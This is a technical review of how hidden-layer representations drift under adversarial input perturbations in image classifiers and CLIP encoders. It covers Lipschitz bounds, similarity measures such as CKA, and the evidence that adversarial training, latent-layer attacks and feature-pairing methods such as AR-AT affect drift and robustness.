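Nearly equal outputs imply much less about hidden layers than exactly equal outputs do. If the first of two classes leads by 10 logits on x and by 20 on x', the KL divergence between the predictions is only about 0.0004 nats, because both are almost certain. Nielsen and colleagues prove a related result for pairs of models. They construct pairs whose KL divergence approaches zero as the token vectors grow longer, while the representations stay fixed and no linear transformation maps one model's representations to the other's. They also found trained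 CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar accuracy but substantially different representations.

### From hidden drift to output change

Small drift does not guarantee a stable output either. Suppose a representation has a single value h and the reader computes 10h − 1. A perturbation that moves h from 0.15 to 0.05 causes a drift of only 0.1, but it lowers the output from 0.5 to −0.5 and changes the predicted class.

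To limit the output change, one also needs the reader's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the reader can stretch the distance between two representations. For any h and h',

‖g(h') − g(h)‖ ≤ K ‖h' − h‖.

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) states this bound for the logits, with a separate constant for the part of the network after each layer. In the example, K is 10 and the output changes by 1, the maximum the bound allows. The reader that returns the first coordinate has K = 1, so the bound allows its output to change by 5, but the output does not change.

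If the logit vector moves by a distance r, the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2 · r. The bound therefore implies that a classifier's prediction cannot change if its largest logit exceeds every other logit by more than √2 · K times the drift.

A bound in the other direction would limit the drift ‖h' − h‖ when the outputs are close. It would require a constant c > 0 such that ‖g(h') − g(h)‖ ≥ c ‖h' − h‖ for all h and h'. No such constant exists if g is linear and has fewer outputs than inputs, because moving h in some direction leaves g(h) unchanged.

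Whether the predicted class changes depends on where the decision boundary is, not on the reader's steepness alone. The reader h − 0.1 is ten times flatter than 10h − 1, but the two have the same sign everywhere and share a boundary at h = 0.1. That boundary is 0.05 from the clean representation, a distance called the margin. A linear classifier's prediction cannot change if the representation drifts by less than the margin, as Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) show in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*.

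A drift smaller than the margin is sufficient but not necessary to keep a reader's prediction the same. For the representation (2, 0), the first-coordinate reader has a margin of 2. The drift of 5 exceeds this margin but runs parallel to the boundary, so the prediction stays the same. The second reader has a margin of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, and the same drift crosses its boundary.

### Growth through the layers

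The same reasoning limits how much an input perturbation can grow before it reaches layer l. The Jacobian J_k of layer k is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Its spectral norm ‖J_k‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. Multiplying the largest such factor for every layer gives

‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ ≤ ‖x' − x‖ · max‖J_1‖ · max‖J_2‖ · … · max‖J_l‖.

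For linear layers separated by activation functions that never increase distances, such as ReLU, the bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) derive this form in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also gives it.

An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. If each of ten layers could at most double the length of a change, the change after the tenth layer would have a length of at most about 1,780.

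The actual drift is usually far smaller than the bound, because a change is rarely stretched by the maximum factor in every layer. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

The product is exact only when each activation layer maps the previous weight matrix's most-stretched output onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised model with random directions and one dominant direction per matrix, Scaman and Virmaux calculate that each activation layer reduces the true maximum by a factor of about π, so for five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the product overestimates the maximum by a factor of about 100. The product also holds for any activation function that does not increase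 distances. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it therefore doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers, so researchers compare the product with a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at a sample of real inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They also sampled a two-dimensional problem at a million points, where the largest Jacobian norm was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and a product bound of 389. Sampled Jacobians are therefore probably a better guide to typical sensitivity, but they provide no guarantee for inputs outside the sample.

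The gap can be even larger in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified a transformer with 145 million parameters and constrained its weights throughout training so that it had a finite Lipschitz bound. When the model matched an ordinary transformer's 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token, the bound was 10^264, yet the model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. A version with a bound below 10, small enough to be a useful guarantee, had 21.2% accuracy.

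### Gradients without a hidden target

Output losses train the earlier layers as well as the last ones, but the output-matching objectives discussed so far set no target for the hidden layers.

By the chain rule, the gradient of an output loss passes back through the Jacobians of the later layers to the weights of every earlier layer. For example, suppose a network has hidden value h = a·x and output b·h, with a = 2 and b = 1, and two inputs x and x' differ by 1. The hidden values then differ by 2, and so do the outputs. If the matching loss is the squared difference between the outputs, its gradient is 4 for a and 8 for b, so a gradient step changes both weights.

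Halving either weight reduces the output difference from 2 to 1. Halving a also halves the hidden drift, while halving b leaves it at 2. The matching loss and the label loss are the same in both cases, because they depend only on the output a·b·x.

In a larger network, the gradient on the hidden representation has no component in the invisible directions, which are those that leave the logits unchanged. If the logits are W·h + b, the gradient of KL(clean||perturbed) with respect to h(x') is Wᵀ(p(x') − p(x)). This is a combination of the rows of W, and every invisible direction is orthogonal to those rows. In the two-coordinate example, the output layer reads only the first coordinate, so the second coordinate, where all of the drift lies, receives no gradient. Training can still reduce invisible drift as a side effect, because the weights that produce it are also used for other inputs.

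Training without a hidden target can still change the hidden layers substantially. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found that standard adversarial training, which also has no hidden target, made the later layers' representations of clean and perturbed inputs much more similar than ordinary training did. In the early layers, up to a third of the network in some cases, these representations were already similar after ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues updated only the final layers in most of their stability training, but their loss did not require this.

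### When hidden drift can still cause errors

If the network returns exactly the same output for every x' in the perturbation ball around x, the original classifier predicts the same class throughout the ball, however far the hidden representations move. No attack within the threat model can then change the prediction, whether it is correct or not.

The predicted class can stay the same even when the clean and perturbed outputs differ. For a clean output of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the smallest KL(clean||perturbed) at which the predicted class can change is 0.244 nats, reached when the two leading classes are level at 0.475 each. If the divergence stays below that value throughout the ball, the predicted class cannot change, whatever happens in the hidden layers.

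Drift can still cause errors when one of these assumptions fails:

- The training search may miss points in the ball where the outputs disagree.
- The input may not come from the training set. Cianfarani and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 98.2% robust accuracy on training images and 44.2% on test images, so stable training outputs are weak evidence of stable test outputs.
- The attacker may make a change outside the threat model, such as a larger perturbation or a different kind of distortion.
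- Another reader may use the hidden layer. It can respond to directions that the original classifier does not use, as the second reader did in the two-coordinate example.

Drift that has no effect on the output at one point can also bring the representation closer to a boundary. Suppose the reader takes a representation (h_1, h_2) and returns h_1 − max(0, h_2 − 5). Its output is 2 at both (2, 0) and (2, 5), but falls to −1 at (2, 8). A slightly stronger perturbation or a better search could therefore expose a failure that the output at (2, 5) did not reveal. Large drift is a reason to test such cases, but it is not itself an error.

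### Measuring drift

The most direct measure is the L2 (Euclidean) distance between the two representations. Typical activation sizes differ between layers and networks, so the distance needs a scale. Mousavi and colleagues measure σ_l, the root-mean-square activation of the original network in layer l on clean speech, and then keep this value fixed. For a single vector with D activations, the normalised drift is

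‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ / (σ_l √D).

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) instead divide the average displacement by the median distance between clean points in the same network. They first compress the representations to three dimensions, so the result also depends on how well the compression preserves distances.

Cosine distance, 1 − h·h'/(‖h‖‖h'‖), compares directions and ignores length. It is 0.63 for the change from (2, 0) to (2, 5) but 0 for the change from (2, 0) to (20, 0), even though a reader with a boundary at 10 would detect the second change. Its typical size also varies between networks. One of Kovalev and Manocha's eight encoders had last-layer distances about a thousand times smaller than the others, and they left it out of their drift comparisons. For the other seven, they used the distance between repeated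 recordings of the same person saying the same sentence as the unit.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of representations instead of single pairs. Let X hold the clean representations of n inputs, one per row, and let Y hold the perturbed ones, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both sets. Rotating all the representations or multiplying them by a constant leaves it at 1, as *POUR* (2025) proves.

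These properties are useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not match. They are less suitable for measuring drift, because the reader's weights stay fixed when the representation rotates. Suppose the hidden value is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and an attack reverses every sign. A reader that uses the sign now misclassifies every input, but CKA is still 1. The table shows how the measures respond to this and other changes.

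| Change | L2, fixed scale | L2, network's own scale | Cosine distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and perturbed activations all shrink to a tenth | Falls to a tenth | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The perturbation doubles every representation | Large | Large | 0 | 1 |
| The perturbation adds the same long vector to every representation | Large | Large | Varies | 1 |
| The perturbation reverses the sign of every representation | Large | Large | 2, the maximum | 1 |

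CKA can also be misleadingly low. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), if two sets of representations are identical, moving one input's representation in one set can reduce their CKA almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate.

Standard CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data when activations greatly outnumber inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem with a debiased version. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that different versions of CKA give different values on the same data, so a CKA value means little unless researchers specify the version. Cianfarani and colleagues used linear CKA with an unbiased estimate from batches of 1,024 images.

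Shrinking activations can make a network look stable when it is not. If training divides every activation in a layer by ten and multiplies the next layer's weights by ten, the outputs stay the same, but the L2 drift, measured on a fixed scale, falls by 90%. The margin in that layer also shrinks tenfold, so the network is no harder to attack. Mousavi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the clean representations close to those of the original network.

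Dividing by the network's own scale cancels this shrinkage but allows a different distortion. A network could spread its clean representations along a direction that perturbations do not affect. If this raised the typical distance between clean points from 4 to 40, a displacement of 1 would measure 0.025 instead of 0.25. For a linear reader, the ratio of drift to margin avoids both problems, as long as the reader does not use the added direction. Shrinkage scales the drift and the margin by the same factor, and the extra spread changes neither. A ratio below 1 guarantees that the reader's prediction is stable, while at a higher ratio the prediction may or may not change.

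## Hidden-layer drift measured in adversarially trained image models

Adversarial training usually reduces hidden drift in image classifiers, even when its loss involves only the output. Most of the evidence comes from standard adversarial training, which compares the output on x' with the label. Some studies also include networks trained with TRADES, MART or another matching loss, but often only as a side comparison, so there is less evidence on output matching.

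### Similarity of clean and perturbed representations

Cianfarani and colleagues compared clean and perturbed representations in a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for two subsets of ImageNet. They trained each network once normally and once with standard adversarial training. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the ImageNet subsets. They then attacked each network with 20 PGD steps and calculated the linear CKA between the clean and perturbed representations at every layer.

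CKA fell almost to zero by the last layers of the ordinary networks, but in the adversarially trained ones it stayed high until about the last 10 layers, out of roughly 80 in the CIFAR-10 network (counting activation and normalisation layers). Training against other kinds of perturbation, such as ℓ2 changes or adversarial noise in an image's JPEG encoding, also gave high similarity, but training against simulated snow did not.

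These results contradict the strong claim that training on outputs has no effect on hidden-layer drift. One possible reason is that each layer in the adversarially trained networks transformed its input less, and so had less opportunity to amplify a perturbation. Consistent with this, distant layers had much more similar representations in these networks than in ordinary ones.

Predictions can still change when CKA is high. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of perturbed ones. The attack changed the prediction on at least 43.4% of the test images, yet the overall arrangement of the representations stayed nearly the same in most layers. Small shifts in the representations can move individual images across a decision boundary without changing that arrangement much.

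The fall in the last layers probably reflects those changed predictions. Cianfarani and colleagues found that pairs of images from the same class contribute more to CKA in deeper layers, where the network groups images by class. An attack that moves an image into another class's group therefore has a large effect on CKA there.

Robust accuracy can rise even when hidden-layer drift increases. When Cianfarani and colleagues widened the CIFAR-10 network eightfold, the clean and perturbed representations became less similar, but robust accuracy rose from 42.92% to 47.15%, and clean accuracy rose too. They suggest that the wider network had enough capacity to represent clean and perturbed images differently.

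Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) concluded in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* that greater similarity between clean and perturbed representations improves robustness. They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of loss, and in each case adversarial training made the two representations much more similar. Training with larger perturbations increased the similarity further, especially near the end of the network. But a larger training perturbation changes the whole network, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of similarity. The results for wider networks show that similarity and robustness don't always increase together, and one can rise while the other falls.

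The leading CIFAR-10 networks from 2024 are larger than these older networks and were trained on far more data, which could change how far their hidden representations drift.

### Networks trained with a matching loss

Cianfarani and colleagues also trained a narrower wide residual network twice, once with standard adversarial training and once with TRADES. The two networks' representations were very similar on clean images and on perturbed images. This suggests that TRADES reduces drift about as much as standard adversarial training does.

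The evidence is indirect, because it compares two networks with each other instead of comparing clean and perturbed representations within the TRADES network. Connecting the two requires a chain of three comparisons:

- TRADES on clean images with standard training on clean images;
- standard training on clean images with standard training on perturbed images;
- standard training on perturbed images with TRADES on perturbed images.

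Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities, and these angles can add up across a chain of comparisons. If each of the three comparisons has a CKA of 0.95, or an angle of 18.2 degrees, the angle between TRADES's clean and perturbed representations could be as large as 54.6 degrees, which is a CKA of 0.58. The true CKA is probably higher, but the three comparisons don't guarantee it.

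Ghofrani and colleagues studied adversarial contrastive learning, which is closer to output matching. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, without labels, to give similar vectors to two versions of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. In the adversarial version, half of the loss compares two augmented copies of an image, and the other half compares the clean image with an adversarial copy. The loss acts on the output of a small network on top of the encoder, so it sets no target for the encoder's intermediate layers.

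The encoder's representations of clean and perturbed images became much more similar than after ordinary training, but similarity dropped across the intermediate layers. Ghofrani and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network with cross-entropy on labelled clean and adversarial images, which reduced the drop and improved robust accuracy.

The lack of labels in training is a more likely cause of the dip than matching at the end of the network, which could leave the middle layers free to drift. Ghofrani and colleagues also trained a supervised contrastive version, which paired clean and adversarial images in the same way but used labels to identify images of the same class, and they describe the dip only for the version without labels. The attacks may also have contributed, since the training attack maximised the contrastive loss, while the main test attack maximised the cross-entropy of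 a classifier added afterwards.

### Overfitting in the later layers

To find where in the network robust overfitting arises, Cianfarani and colleagues compared each layer's clean representations after every epoch with its clean representations after the 100th and final epoch.

The first two of the network's three blocks were close to their final state after only ten epochs. Under standard adversarial training, the loss on perturbed validation images began to rise after about 30 epochs, while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the third block's representations moved away from their state at epoch 30 and could change sharply between one epoch and the next, while the earlier layers hardly changed.

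The instability depended on network size and attack strength. The narrowest network stayed stable at every perturbation limit. At high limits such as 16/255, instability began sooner and reached earlier layers. Cianfarani and colleagues therefore suggest regularising the deeper layers more strongly or reducing their capacity, but they tested neither.

The pattern disappeared under TRADES training, a measured difference that favours output matching over standard adversarial training. However, the comparison is between epochs, not between clean and perturbed inputs. It shows that the later layers changed more steadily during TRADES training, but it does not show that they drifted less under attack.

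### Attacks placed directly in a hidden layer

Another way to test the hidden layers is to perturb them directly. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) split a network into a hidden map h and a reader g, as in the previous section. They ran PGD on the hidden representation h(x) instead of the image, looking for a nearby vector that g misclassified. Their networks used standard adversarial training, with no matching term.

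Kumari and colleagues based the size of the hidden perturbation on the drift that ordinary attacks produce. For each layer, they attacked the test images and recorded the largest change in any single activation. They averaged these changes over the images and limited the hidden perturbation in proportion to the average. The limit therefore differs from layer to layer and has no fixed equivalent on the pixel scale.

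The readers were less robust to these perturbations than the whole network was to input perturbations. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved to deeper layers, then partly recovered in the last few. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Kumari and colleagues also used random noise to estimate how much the whole network and its later layers amplified small changes. Adversarial training reduced this amplification for the whole network, but not consistently for the later layers. Together with the similarity results, this suggests that adversarial training protects the output partly by reducing drift in the earlier layers, while the later layers remain sensitive to the drift that reaches them.

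Their remedy, latent adversarial training, fine-tunes an adversarially trained network for a few epochs. Each step has three parts:

1. Run PGD on the image to find an adversarial example.
2. Run PGD on the clean image's hidden representation at one chosen layer.
3. Update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two label losses. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best weights were 0.2 for the image attack and 0.8 for the hidden attack.

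The hidden-layer part of the loss compares the prediction with the label and does not penalise the distance between clean and perturbed representations. It therefore trains the later layers to tolerate drift but does not directly train the earlier layers to reduce it.

The table compares latent adversarial training with the same amount of extra standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for all datasets except MNIST, where it is 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet classes into nine categories.

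| Dataset | Robust, standard | Robust, latent | Clean, standard | Clean, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on every dataset except MNIST, where it was already high. Training on random noise in the hidden layer instead of worst-case perturbations had almost no effect, with 46.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random perturbations of the image were also a poor substitute for worst-case ones.

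These gains may be overstated for two reasons. Kumari and colleagues reported the best-performing layer for each dataset, which favours their method. Their white-box tests also relied on PGD, which was later found to overestimate the robustness of MART and some TRADES networks. However, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network kept its advantage under several black-box attacks, including SPSA, so the gain isn't obviously due to gradient masking. The 53.04% is not comparable with the 53.08% that TRADES reached under AutoAttack, a stronger test that appeared only in 2020.

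### Which hidden perturbations can an input produce?

A successful attack on a hidden layer does not necessarily expose a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The attacker controls only the image, so the representations that matter are those in the reachable set,

R = {h(x + δ) : δ in S},

where S is the set of allowed input perturbations. A direct hidden attack can choose vectors outside R.

For example, suppose the input is a single number x and the hidden layer is h(x) = (x, x). The readout computes h_1 − h_2 + 0.05 and predicts a class from the sign. At x = 1, the output is 0.05. An attack on the hidden layer that can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 can choose (0.9, 1.1), which lowers the output to −0.15 and changes the prediction. But changing x cannot change the output, because the two coordinates are equal for every input.

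Large networks have similar constraints. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while an early layer with 160 channels of 32 by 32 activations has 163,840. Images can therefore reach only a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions within the layer's 163,840-dimensional space. In deeper layers with fewer activations than the image has values, dimension may no longer be a constraint, but the small size of S still limits how far the representation can move. Activation functions add further limits. A ReLU, for instance, never outputs a negative value.

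The perturbation limit that Kumari and colleagues set also allows changes much larger than real drift. If an input attack changes one of 10,000 activations by 1 and each of the others by 0.1, the drift has a Euclidean length of about 10. A hidden attack that may change every activation by 1 can produce a perturbation with a length of 100.

Robustness to hidden perturbations can still guarantee robustness to input perturbations. If the reader classifies every vector in some region correctly, and that region contains all of R, then no allowed input can fool the network. Robustness to input perturbations does not guarantee robustness to hidden ones, as the copying example shows. Kumari and colleagues' limit does not guarantee input robustness, because they based it on average drift and some images may drift further.

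Their own experiments suggest that allowed changes to the input image could not exploit most of the additional weakness in the hidden layers. Their latent attack first found a harmful perturbation of the hidden representation, then searched for an allowed image whose hidden representation was as close as possible to the perturbed one. It repeated both searches several times. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under 10-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The latent attack was clearly stronger only on MNIST, where accuracy was 90.78%, compared with 92.52% under 100-step PGD.

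### Input attacks that use hidden features

An attack can also use information from the hidden layers while still changing only the image, which avoids the problem of unreachable perturbations. In 2021, Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, introduced an attack of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and train a small classifier on the output of each of its residual blocks.
2. Choose one of these hidden classifiers, usually the one on the second-to-last block.
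3. At each attack step, blend the hidden classifier's logits with the network's final logits, after rescaling both.
4. Move the image in the direction that raises the cross-entropy of the blend, and keep it within the perturbation limit.
5. If the hidden classifier already misclassifies the image, use only the final logits.

The attack succeeds only if the original network misclassifies the image. Yu and colleagues also used several existing improvements, including momentum, shrinking step sizes and separate searches for each wrong class.

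The table shows the accuracy of three published CIFAR-10 networks. The MART network used extra unlabelled images.

| Training | Originally reported | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 53.29% | 52.32% | 49.21% | 49.09% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| MART | 65.04% | 62.55% | 56.29% | 56.07% |

LAFEAT reduced accuracy to 3.5 to 9 points below the originally reported figures, but AutoAttack had already found all but 0.12 to 0.22 points of that drop. That remainder was not meaningfully larger for TRADES than for standard adversarial training, so these results do not suggest that output matching left an unusually large weakness in the hidden layers.

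In a separate test, Yu and colleagues isolated the contribution of the hidden features by running their attack with and without the hidden classifier on a network trained with standard adversarial training. Accuracy was 41.05% with the classifier and 41.21% without it, compared with 47.06% under PGD, so most of the improvement over PGD came from the other changes to the attack. Across 14 published defences, they found that hidden features made the largest average contribution of the attack's components. However, several of those defences were much weaker than their original reports had suggested. One that had reported 77.68% robust accuracy fell to 1.35% under AutoAttack and 0.21% under LAFEAT.

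In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (2023), Jin, Zhang and colleagues found larger gaps in CIFAR-10 networks they had trained themselves without data augmentation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and LAFEAT.

| Training | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, LAFEAT | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 38.02% | 37.05% | 44.24% | 41.71% |
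| TRADES | 43.38% | 42.02% | 47.57% | 45.31% |
| MART | 44.36% | 40.14% | 49.34% | 45.90% |

LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack for TRADES and by 3.4 to 4.2 points more for MART. Part of this gap may come from an unusually weak AutoAttack evaluation. Another ResNet-18, trained with adversarial weight perturbation, was more accurate under AutoAttack (47.36%) than under 100-step PGD (47.07%), even though AutoAttack includes versions of PGD. The MART ResNet-18 was also only 0.32 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, whereas Wang, Ye and colleagues measured a difference of almost 7 points for a ResNet-18 trained with MART.

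Jin and colleagues' drift measurements are more informative than the accuracy gaps. For the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, LAFEAT moved the last convolutional layer's representation less than PGD did, on average, but lowered accuracy more, to 37.05% compared with 38.75% under PGD.

The direction of the drift helps explain this result. Jin and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's drift under PGD and the direction in which changing that layer would most increase the loss. The average cosine was positive in every layer for standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. PGD's drift therefore tends to point in directions that increase the loss, but it also includes movement that contributes little to the error, so a more efficient attack can cause the same error with less movement.

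They also assigned each hidden representation to the class with the nearest average representation. Under PGD, this rule's accuracy in the deepest layers approached the network's. Under LAFEAT, it stayed higher than the network's, including for TRADES and MART. Some perturbed images therefore remained nearest to the correct class in the hidden layers even though the network misclassified them. A monitor that detected only large movements away from the correct class would miss these failures.

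### Drift curves for CLIP encoders

Recent measurements extend to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space and classifies an image by comparing its embedding with text descriptions of the classes. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured how far an image's final embedding moves when they add random noise:

τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + noise)‖,

where F is the image encoder. They calculated τ for clean images and for adversarial images, then compared the two averages as the noise became stronger. The curves therefore show how stable each embedding is, not how far the attack moved it from the clean one.

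In a CLIP encoder without adversarial training, weak noise moved adversarial embeddings slightly less than clean ones, but stronger noise moved them much further. The same reversal appeared in the average over eight image datasets with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to the images' colours and geometry.

Malik and colleagues suggest that the attack moves an embedding into a small, fragile region, where weak noise leaves it but strong noise pushes it out. In support of this, strong noise moved adversarial embeddings closer to those of clean images with the same noise. It also restored many correct predictions. An attack with a limit of 4/255 reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%, but adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised it to 60.5%. These attacks did not account for the noise, so the 60.5% figure does not measure robustness to an attacker who knows about it.

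The difference between the curves largely disappeared in two adversarially trained encoders, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L. FARE's training is a form of output matching because it keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. DeltaCLIP-L was adversarially trained on a much larger collection of images and captions. Both results agree with the earlier finding that adversarial training makes clean and perturbed representations more alike.

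However, the two encoders' average accuracy under attack on the same eight datasets differed greatly, at 49.86% for DeltaCLIP-L and 25.86% for FARE. Encoders can therefore drift by similar amounts under random noise even when one of them makes frequent errors under attack. The CIFAR-10 networks likewise combined high CKA with frequent errors under attack. The CLIP curves also cover only the final embedding, so they don't show how much the encoder's earlier layers drift.

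## Training losses that constrain hidden layers

Several training methods act on the hidden layers directly instead of relying on the output loss alone. Some penalise drift, the distance between clean and perturbed representations. Others perturb the hidden layers during training so that later layers learn to tolerate drift, and still others constrain the gradients of the loss at each layer. Many of these methods improve accuracy, but in the experiments that allow a comparison, lower drift explains little of the improvement.

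### Feature pairing

Feature pairing applies the idea of logit pairing to a hidden layer. The simplest version is

loss = α · CE(p(x'), y) + β · CE(p(x), y) + γ · d(h_l(x), h_l(x')),

where CE is the cross-entropy, d is a distance, and α, β and γ are weights. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained networks with this loss on CIFAR-10, using cosine distance at the last hidden layer. ResNet-18 reached 82.93% clean accuracy and 46.50% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On the larger WRN-34-10, feature pairing reached only 41.17% under AutoAttack, more than 10 points below TRADES.

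Waseda and colleagues attribute these poor results to two problems. One is gradient conflict, in which a training step that reduces one loss increases another because their gradients point in opposing directions. Under simple feature pairing, more than 40% of the network's weights received opposing gradients from the label losses and the pairing term. Larger batches did not reduce the conflict, so small samples were not the cause.

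The conflict arises because the pairing term moves both representations, just as the KL term in TRADES moves both outputs. Suppose the hidden value is 2 on the clean input and −1 on the perturbed one, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. If both values can move freely, a gradient step of size 0.1 on their squared distance moves the perturbed value to −0.4, which helps, but also moves the clean value to 1.4, closer to the boundary. The loss splits into these two effects:

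d(h, h') = ½ [d(h', sg(h)) + d(sg(h'), h)],

where h and h' are the two representations and sg is the stop-gradient operation. When Waseda and colleagues minimised only the second term, which moves the clean representation, the conflict was strong. Minimising only the first term largely removed it.

The other problem comes from batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the batch mean from each channel, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Clean and perturbed images have different activation statistics. If a channel has a variance of 1 on both but a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Normalising with those values gives the clean images a mean of −0.71 and the perturbed ones 0.71, so neither group is centred at zero.

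### AR-AT

Waseda and colleagues' remedy, Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training (AR-AT), uses the loss

loss = α · CE(p(x'), y) + β · CE(p_aux(x), y) + γ · average over l of d(q_l(h_l(x')), sg(h_l,aux(x))).

It differs from simple feature pairing in four ways:

- A stop-gradient applies to the clean representation.
- "Aux" marks a second set of batch normalisation layers, which process only clean images. The main set processes only perturbed images, and both sets share all other weights.
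- The predictor q_l, a small two-layer network, estimates the clean representation from the perturbed one. Perturbed representations vary between training steps, and the predictor absorbs some of this variation.
- The weight α equals the clean accuracy in the previous epoch, and β is 1 − α. Training therefore shifts towards perturbed images as clean accuracy rises.

After training, AR-AT discards the predictors and the auxiliary normalisation layers. All test images pass through the main normalisation layers, so AutoAttack can test the network like any other.

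The table shows how the first two changes affected CIFAR-10 accuracy. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feature pairing | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% |
| With both | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% |

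Gradient conflict alone does not explain the poor results. On ResNet-18, the stop-gradient raised the average cosine similarity between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet robust accuracy fell. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the weaker pairing let clean and perturbed activations move further apart, which worsened the normalisation problem. Separate normalisation helped in every setting and accounted for most of the gain in robust accuracy on WRN-34-10. On ResNet-18, adding the predictor to the stop-gradient and separate normalisation did not change the accuracy of 49.30% under AutoAttack. It raised clean accuracy to 87.23%, although a similar test in the same paper gives 86.29%.

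Waseda and colleagues also ran the finished ResNet-18 with the auxiliary normalisation layers, keeping all other weights the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%, so the network's robustness depended heavily on which normalisation layers it used.

By default, AR-AT pairs every ReLU output in the network's last stage. On WRN-34-10, this gave 90.81% clean accuracy and 52.72% accuracy under PGD. Pairing only the last hidden layer gave 88.87% and 52.50%. Also pairing an earlier stage lowered accuracy under PGD to 50.74%. Waseda and colleagues tested these choices only with PGD, so small differences may not hold under AutoAttack.

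### AR-AT compared with TRADES

The complete method mainly improves clean accuracy. The table compares it with TRADES on the same architectures and training images.

| Dataset | Network | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | AR-AT: clean | AR-AT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81.25% | 48.54% | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 84.33% | 51.75% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
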